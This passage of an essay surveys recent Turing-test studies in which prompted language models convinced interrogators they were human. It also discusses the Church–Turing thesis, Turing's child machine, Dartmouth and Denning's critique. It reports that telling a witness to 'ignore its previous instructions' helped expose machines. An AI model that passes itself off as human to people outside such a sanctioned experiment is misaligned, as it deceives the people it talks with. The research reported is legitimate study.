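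Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played both with and without a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, they received only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The study also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a weak machine. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes with another 205 people, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available.

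The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Turing's forecast corresponds to 30 per cent or more.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
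| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

With the persona prompt, the models easily reached the score that Turing predicted, about 25 years late. Without it, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached it overall but fell just short among the undergraduates. The models also needed much more memory than he expected. At the usual 16 binary digits each, the 405 billion adjustable numbers in LLaMa-3.1-405B take up about 6,000 times the 10⁹ digits he predicted. Coincidentally, his prediction was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine.

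ELIZA's score suggests that 30 per cent is a low standard. Some interrogators judged it human because they thought an AI would never be so rude or sarcastic. They expected an AI to behave like a modern chatbot, so a crude program could seem human just by behaving differently.

#### A failure and a pass without time limits

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit and had 37 interrogators each question a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. All but one identified the machine. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed other researchers' tests.

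The evidence for that explanation is weak. The length of the game had no significant effect on accuracy in Temtsin and colleagues' own experiment, and the models in Jones and Bergen's experiment still passed when the time was tripled. The choice of model and prompt probably matters more. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, almost the opposite of the slangy persona that worked well elsewhere.

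Their experiment is still valuable because they also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. By Turing's standard, a machine has to match this score. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the persona prompt exceeded it, and LLaMa came within about a point. The comparison is rough, since the experiments had different participants and conditions, but it suggests that these models have passed Turing's actual test as well as fulfilling his forecast.

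Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit. In May 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to do worse than models had done in English. The 36 completed games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, judges whose true accuracy was 60 per cent might easily have produced the same result, but a true accuracy of 70 per cent would be much harder to reconcile with it.

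#### What a pass shows

Turing imagined interrogators asking about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since machines can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

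This fits the results better than the idea that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than the people it beat. Interrogators chose it because it matched their expectations of a person more closely than the real person did. Those expectations can be unreliable. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on language style, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. In the American games, asking about human experiences was among the least helpful strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about such experiences. Machines can therefore now talk well about feelings, which also makes Turing's oral examination less persuasive than it was in 1950.

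The strength of the evidence also depends on who asks the questions. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few of them tried this. Passing after hours of questioning by people who knew the machine's weaknesses would be much better evidence of intelligence than passing after five minutes of small talk. Even then, the machine might only be very good at imitating people, a possibility that the reply to Block does not rule out.

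Bergen also thinks the models' need for a persona prompt suggests that they can seem human but may be less able to work out how to do it. The Finnish result is evidence against this for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write a prompt for the imitator. The model passed using that prompt, with only an added rule about the length of its answers.

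## Whether a mind is a machine, and Turing's place in AI

### Three readings of the thesis

A machine that passes for human in conversation might still work quite differently from a human mind. Whether the mind is itself a kind of machine is a separate question, and Nick comes to it through the Church–Turing thesis. His 2023 essay gives three readings:

- All computing devices are equivalent to Turing machines.
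- A person computing by an algorithm is equivalent to a Turing machine.
- Human intelligence is equivalent in power to a Turing machine.

Nick says that each reading is stronger than the one before, although the first two are equivalent if an algorithm is just a mechanical procedure. The third is a much bigger claim. Turing's argument about the clerk with pencil and paper works only because the clerk uses no insight, so the second reading covers someone who multiplies 101 by 11 using the school method, but not someone who invents a better method. The first would cover the mind only if the mind were a computing device, which is what is in dispute.

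People disagree about only half of the third reading, which is whether a person can do anything that a Turing machine can't. They agree on the other half, since a person plainly can't do everything a Turing machine can, because people forget things and die.

To show that they can't, we need a further premise, such as that the brain obeys physical laws whose effects a computer can calculate. Turing believed something like this. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a letter he sent to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951. In it, Turing wrote that if what we know about a neuron amounts to a set of probabilities, a large and fast enough computer could calculate samples of what a network of neurons would do. He thought the difference between machine and brain was "largely a quantitative matter". This is a claim about neurons, so no theorem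 about computation can prove it.

Turing didn't think the brain was a digital computer, because a small difference in the size of a nerve impulse can have a large effect, but he thought a digital computer could still imitate it. Suppose an analogue machine, asked for the value of π, types an answer that is slightly off. A digital computer can't predict that answer exactly, but it can choose at random from values between 3.12 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and an interrogator will struggle to tell the two machines apart.

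Nick writes that accepting the third reading means accepting that humans are machines, and he calls whether they are AI's ultimate philosophical question. If they are, no human intellectual ability is beyond computers in principle, but otherwise people may be able to do something that no program will ever match. Nick goes too far when he adds that our attitude to the Church–Turing thesis determines our answer. His own example of Gödel shows that someone can accept the thesis about mechanical procedures and still deny that the mind is a machine.

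### Gödel's dissent and the mathematical objection

According to Nick, Gödel accepted the first two readings but not the third. He thought there might be mental processes that no machine could carry out. In a postscript that Nick paraphrases, Gödel wrote that whether such processes exist doesn't affect whether we have defined "mechanical procedure" correctly. His views are consistent, since defining mechanical procedures correctly doesn't imply that every procedure is mechanical.

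Nick reports this only as a possibility that Gödel allowed. The best-known argument that people do surpass machines starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Turing (1950) called it the mathematical objection and restated it using his own 1936 result, because that result is directly about machines.

In Turing's version, the interrogator describes a machine D and asks the machine in the game, M, whether D will ever answer "Yes" to any question. Suppose D works out M's reply to this question and does the opposite, answering "Yes" if M says "No" and never answering "Yes" if M says "Yes". M must then give a wrong answer or none, however long it has. A person watching can see that M's answer is wrong, and the objection is that people must therefore have an ability that machines lack.

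Turing's short reply was that the theorem proves that every machine has a limit, while people have only asserted that they have no such limit. He didn't think this was enough, because our feeling of superiority over M is genuine. But people often give wrong answers too, and a person who spots M's mistake has beaten only M. Another machine might be cleverer than that person, and nobody could beat all machines at once.

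This reply is good, and the case for it is stronger than Turing made it. If we ask someone "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", either "yes" or "no" will be wrong, and onlookers can see why. We don't conclude that the onlookers have a mental power that the person lacks. The version based on Gödel's theorem has another weakness. We can see that the unprovable statement is true only if we know that the formal system contains no contradiction, and for a complicated system we may not know that.

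The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had put a similar argument to a seminar in Manchester in October 1949. According to Gonçalves, Polanyi later recalled that Turing had shown there how a machine could keep producing unprovable statements of Gödel's kind and adding them as axioms. So a machine can imitate the step that is supposed to take a person beyond it, although there are still statements the improved machine cannot prove.

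The mathematical objection therefore doesn't show that Gödel's non-mechanical processes exist. Turing didn't rule them out either, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. He compared studying the mind to peeling an onion. We strip off one mechanical layer after another, and may find in the end that there was nothing else. He called such comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief". He thought only a machine that did well in the imitation game would give his view satisfactory support, so he turned to how someone might build one.

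### The child machine

Turing thought the main difficulty was programming. He wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He proposed a quicker method, which was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped a child's mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

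The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will help.

Turing proposed teaching the child machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. The machine doesn't have to feel anything. Proudfoot (2017) describes an earlier design of Turing's, the P-type machine, which had one input for "pleasure" and another for "pain". Turing taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

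He also saw that rewards and punishments couldn't be enough, because if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information conveyed can't exceed the number of signals given. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The machine therefore also needs "unemotional" channels through which the teacher can give it orders in a language.

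Today's language models resemble the child machine in important ways. As Zhu points out, a neural network starts with random settings and becomes capable through training, without anyone writing rules for it. It first learns by predicting text. Every passage contains the right answer, so the network gets much more information than rewards alone could provide. Developers then train it with rewards based on people's judgements of its answers. Zhu also describes a shift around 2025 towards reinforcement learning, the modern form of learning from reward, to improve how models reason. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and that is still true of the people who train models.

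Turing wondered whether a mind could be like an atomic pile, which sustains a reaction only above a critical size. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) also compares this to the way models suddenly become able to add numbers once they are large enough. The comparison is loose, because Turing was describing a mind in which one idea sets off several more, and Gonçalves notes that addition seems to appear suddenly partly because a sum is either right or wrong.

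Language models differ from what Turing imagined mostly in their education. They learn mainly from text that people wrote for one another, while Turing imagined a teacher who might point things out and name them, as with a child. Gonçalves adds that language models learn inefficiently and use a great deal of power, whereas Turing took as his model a child's brain, which uses little.

Turing might also have objected to some of today's training. In 1951 he warned that a teacher could easily choose experiences that gave the machine a structure planned in advance, which he called "a gross form of cheating". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. By that rule, the high scores of models told to act like a slangy young introvert would count for less. But Turing was less strict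 in 1950, when he expected a machine "programmed for playing the game" to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

### Turing and the founders of AI

Zhu writes that the 1950 paper directly inspired the Dartmouth workshop, the 1956 summer meeting in New Hampshire that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon organised it. Shannon and McCarthy certainly knew the paper. Gonçalves found that Shannon visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950 and cited the paper in 1953. That year Shannon and McCarthy invited Turing to contribute to the book *Automata Studies*, but Turing declined because he was working on biological form. The book's preface, published in 1956, discussed "the Turing definition of thinking".

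The organisers similarly defined the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that we would call intelligent in a human. This is good evidence that Turing influenced their definition, but it doesn't show that his paper prompted the workshop.

Zhu's other evidence concerns the 1936 paper. In the summer of 1952 McCarthy and Minsky worked for Shannon at Bell Laboratories, where they became interested in whether Turing machines could provide a theory of intelligent activity. Soon afterwards they explained Turing machines to Ray Solomonoff, one of only three people who stayed for the whole workshop. He called it "a real revelation" because it helped him easily grasp results in logic that had baffled him.

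Ray Solomonoff had wanted to build a thinking machine before he learned about Turing's work, which, for him at least, provided a better language for that ambition. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026) traces his search for a general way of solving problems back to 1942, when he was about 16. In 1950 he wrote that cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had been his main scientific interest for four or five years.

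The theory of computation also shaped the workshop's agenda. Zach (2006), in *Dartmouth AI Conference 50 Years Ago*, highlights an item in the funding proposal on the "size of a calculation". If a machine can check answers to a problem, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. The organisers wanted a measure of efficiency that would exclude this method. Their question belongs to the early history of computational complexity, the subject of Nick's 2022 essay.

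The Dartmouth organisers differed from Turing on how to build an intelligent machine. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Turing hoped that a machine could learn much of its behaviour without anyone describing it first. A few people at Dartmouth worked on learning, including Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play draughts. But the workshop's best-known result was the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which proved theorems by manipulating symbols. Minsky later said that Solomonoff's ideas about symbols had completely replaced his own early theories of how neural networks might learn. The founders stated the problem as Turing had, but for decades most of the field neglected learning,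 the solution he preferred.

Turing had even less influence on some builders of early computers. Communications of the ACM's *Turing's 1936 Paper and the First Dutch Computers* reports that some researchers relied on the 1936 paper, while others achieved a great deal without knowing who Turing was. *New evidence re von Neumann's view of Turing in 1945* announces an article whose title states that John von Neumann thought Turing's universal machine was "simple and neat", but that this didn't tell him how to design a computer. AI's founders would probably have had computers to work with even if Turing had never written the paper. He influenced them through theory and through his argument that it was reasonable to expect intelligence of a machine.

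### Denning's criticism

The American computer scientist Peter Denning, best known for his work on how computers manage memory, argues in *Turing's Mistake* (2027) that Turing's influence put AI on the wrong path. He blames Turing for the ideas that human intelligence can exist without a body, and so in software, and that an imitation game can confirm it.

His main argument is about tacit knowledge, what people know but can't put into words. The publisher's announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists the five kinds Denning thinks machine learning misses: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. A computer can work only on what someone or something has encoded in physical form. Denning argues that tacit knowledge resists encoding, so language models handle words without knowing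 what they mean.

One of his examples is Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries, and Denning says that these still didn't give a program enough common sense to be an expert. Similarly, a violinist can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how.

Polanyi, who later made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, raised a similar point at the 1949 seminar. He distinguished the rules of a logical system from the informal rules that govern our behaviour. Turing answered in the 1950 paper that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. But it doesn't follow that our behaviour obeys no laws, because there may be laws we don't know.

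Cyc's failure is good evidence that people can't write down all their common sense, but much weaker evidence that a machine can't acquire it, because a machine can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. Few people could explain what makes a sentence sound natural, yet, as Gonçalves points out, language models have mastered language from patterns of use. Denning also says that neural networks will develop tacit knowledge of their own that humans can't understand. If so, a computer can hold knowledge that nobody can put into words, and Denning needs another reason to think that human tacit knowledge is beyond computers.

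The evidence of 2026 also counts against Denning's predictions. He says that larger language models won't acquire culture or achieve the aim of the Turing test, which he describes as thought indistinguishable from human thought. But ChatGPT 5.2 did reasonably well in the Finnish test, even against judges who looked for colloquial Finnish. Denning also counts intuition and spontaneous creativity as tacit knowledge. Claude probably contributed something like mathematical intuition to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November, unless all the intuition came from Alpöge.

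Denning could reply that a machine can imitate our culture without understanding it. His claim would then be about what goes on inside the machine, and no result in conversation or mathematics could refute it. He says a robot can't grasp how a musician feels when playing, and he may be right. But his point is close to Jefferson's objection about the sonnet, and it doesn't imply that a machine must perform worse than people.

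His argument is stronger for physical skills. Chatting in Finnish or proving a theorem doesn't show that a machine could play the violin well or look after a small child. Zhu describes reinforcement learning as spreading from games to physical robots, so experiments can settle whether machines can learn such skills.

Turing did consider the role of the body. In 1948 he called languages the most impressive thing a machine could learn, but he chose chess because languages seemed to depend too much on senses and movement. By 1950 he thought a machine might learn without legs or eyes, and gave the example of Helen Keller, who was educated despite being deaf and blind. He also suggested that researchers try both abstract work such as chess and teaching English to a machine with the best sense organs money could buy. His worry in 1948 was close to Denning's view, but language models have since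 learned to converse from text alone.

Denning also warns that machines may never understand unstated human context well enough for us to align them reliably with our intentions. He considers networks of AI agents with less than human intelligence a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. The first warning doesn't depend on his claim that human-level AI is impossible. A machine that understood most of our unstated wishes could still do serious harm by missing one, and a more capable machine could do more harm.
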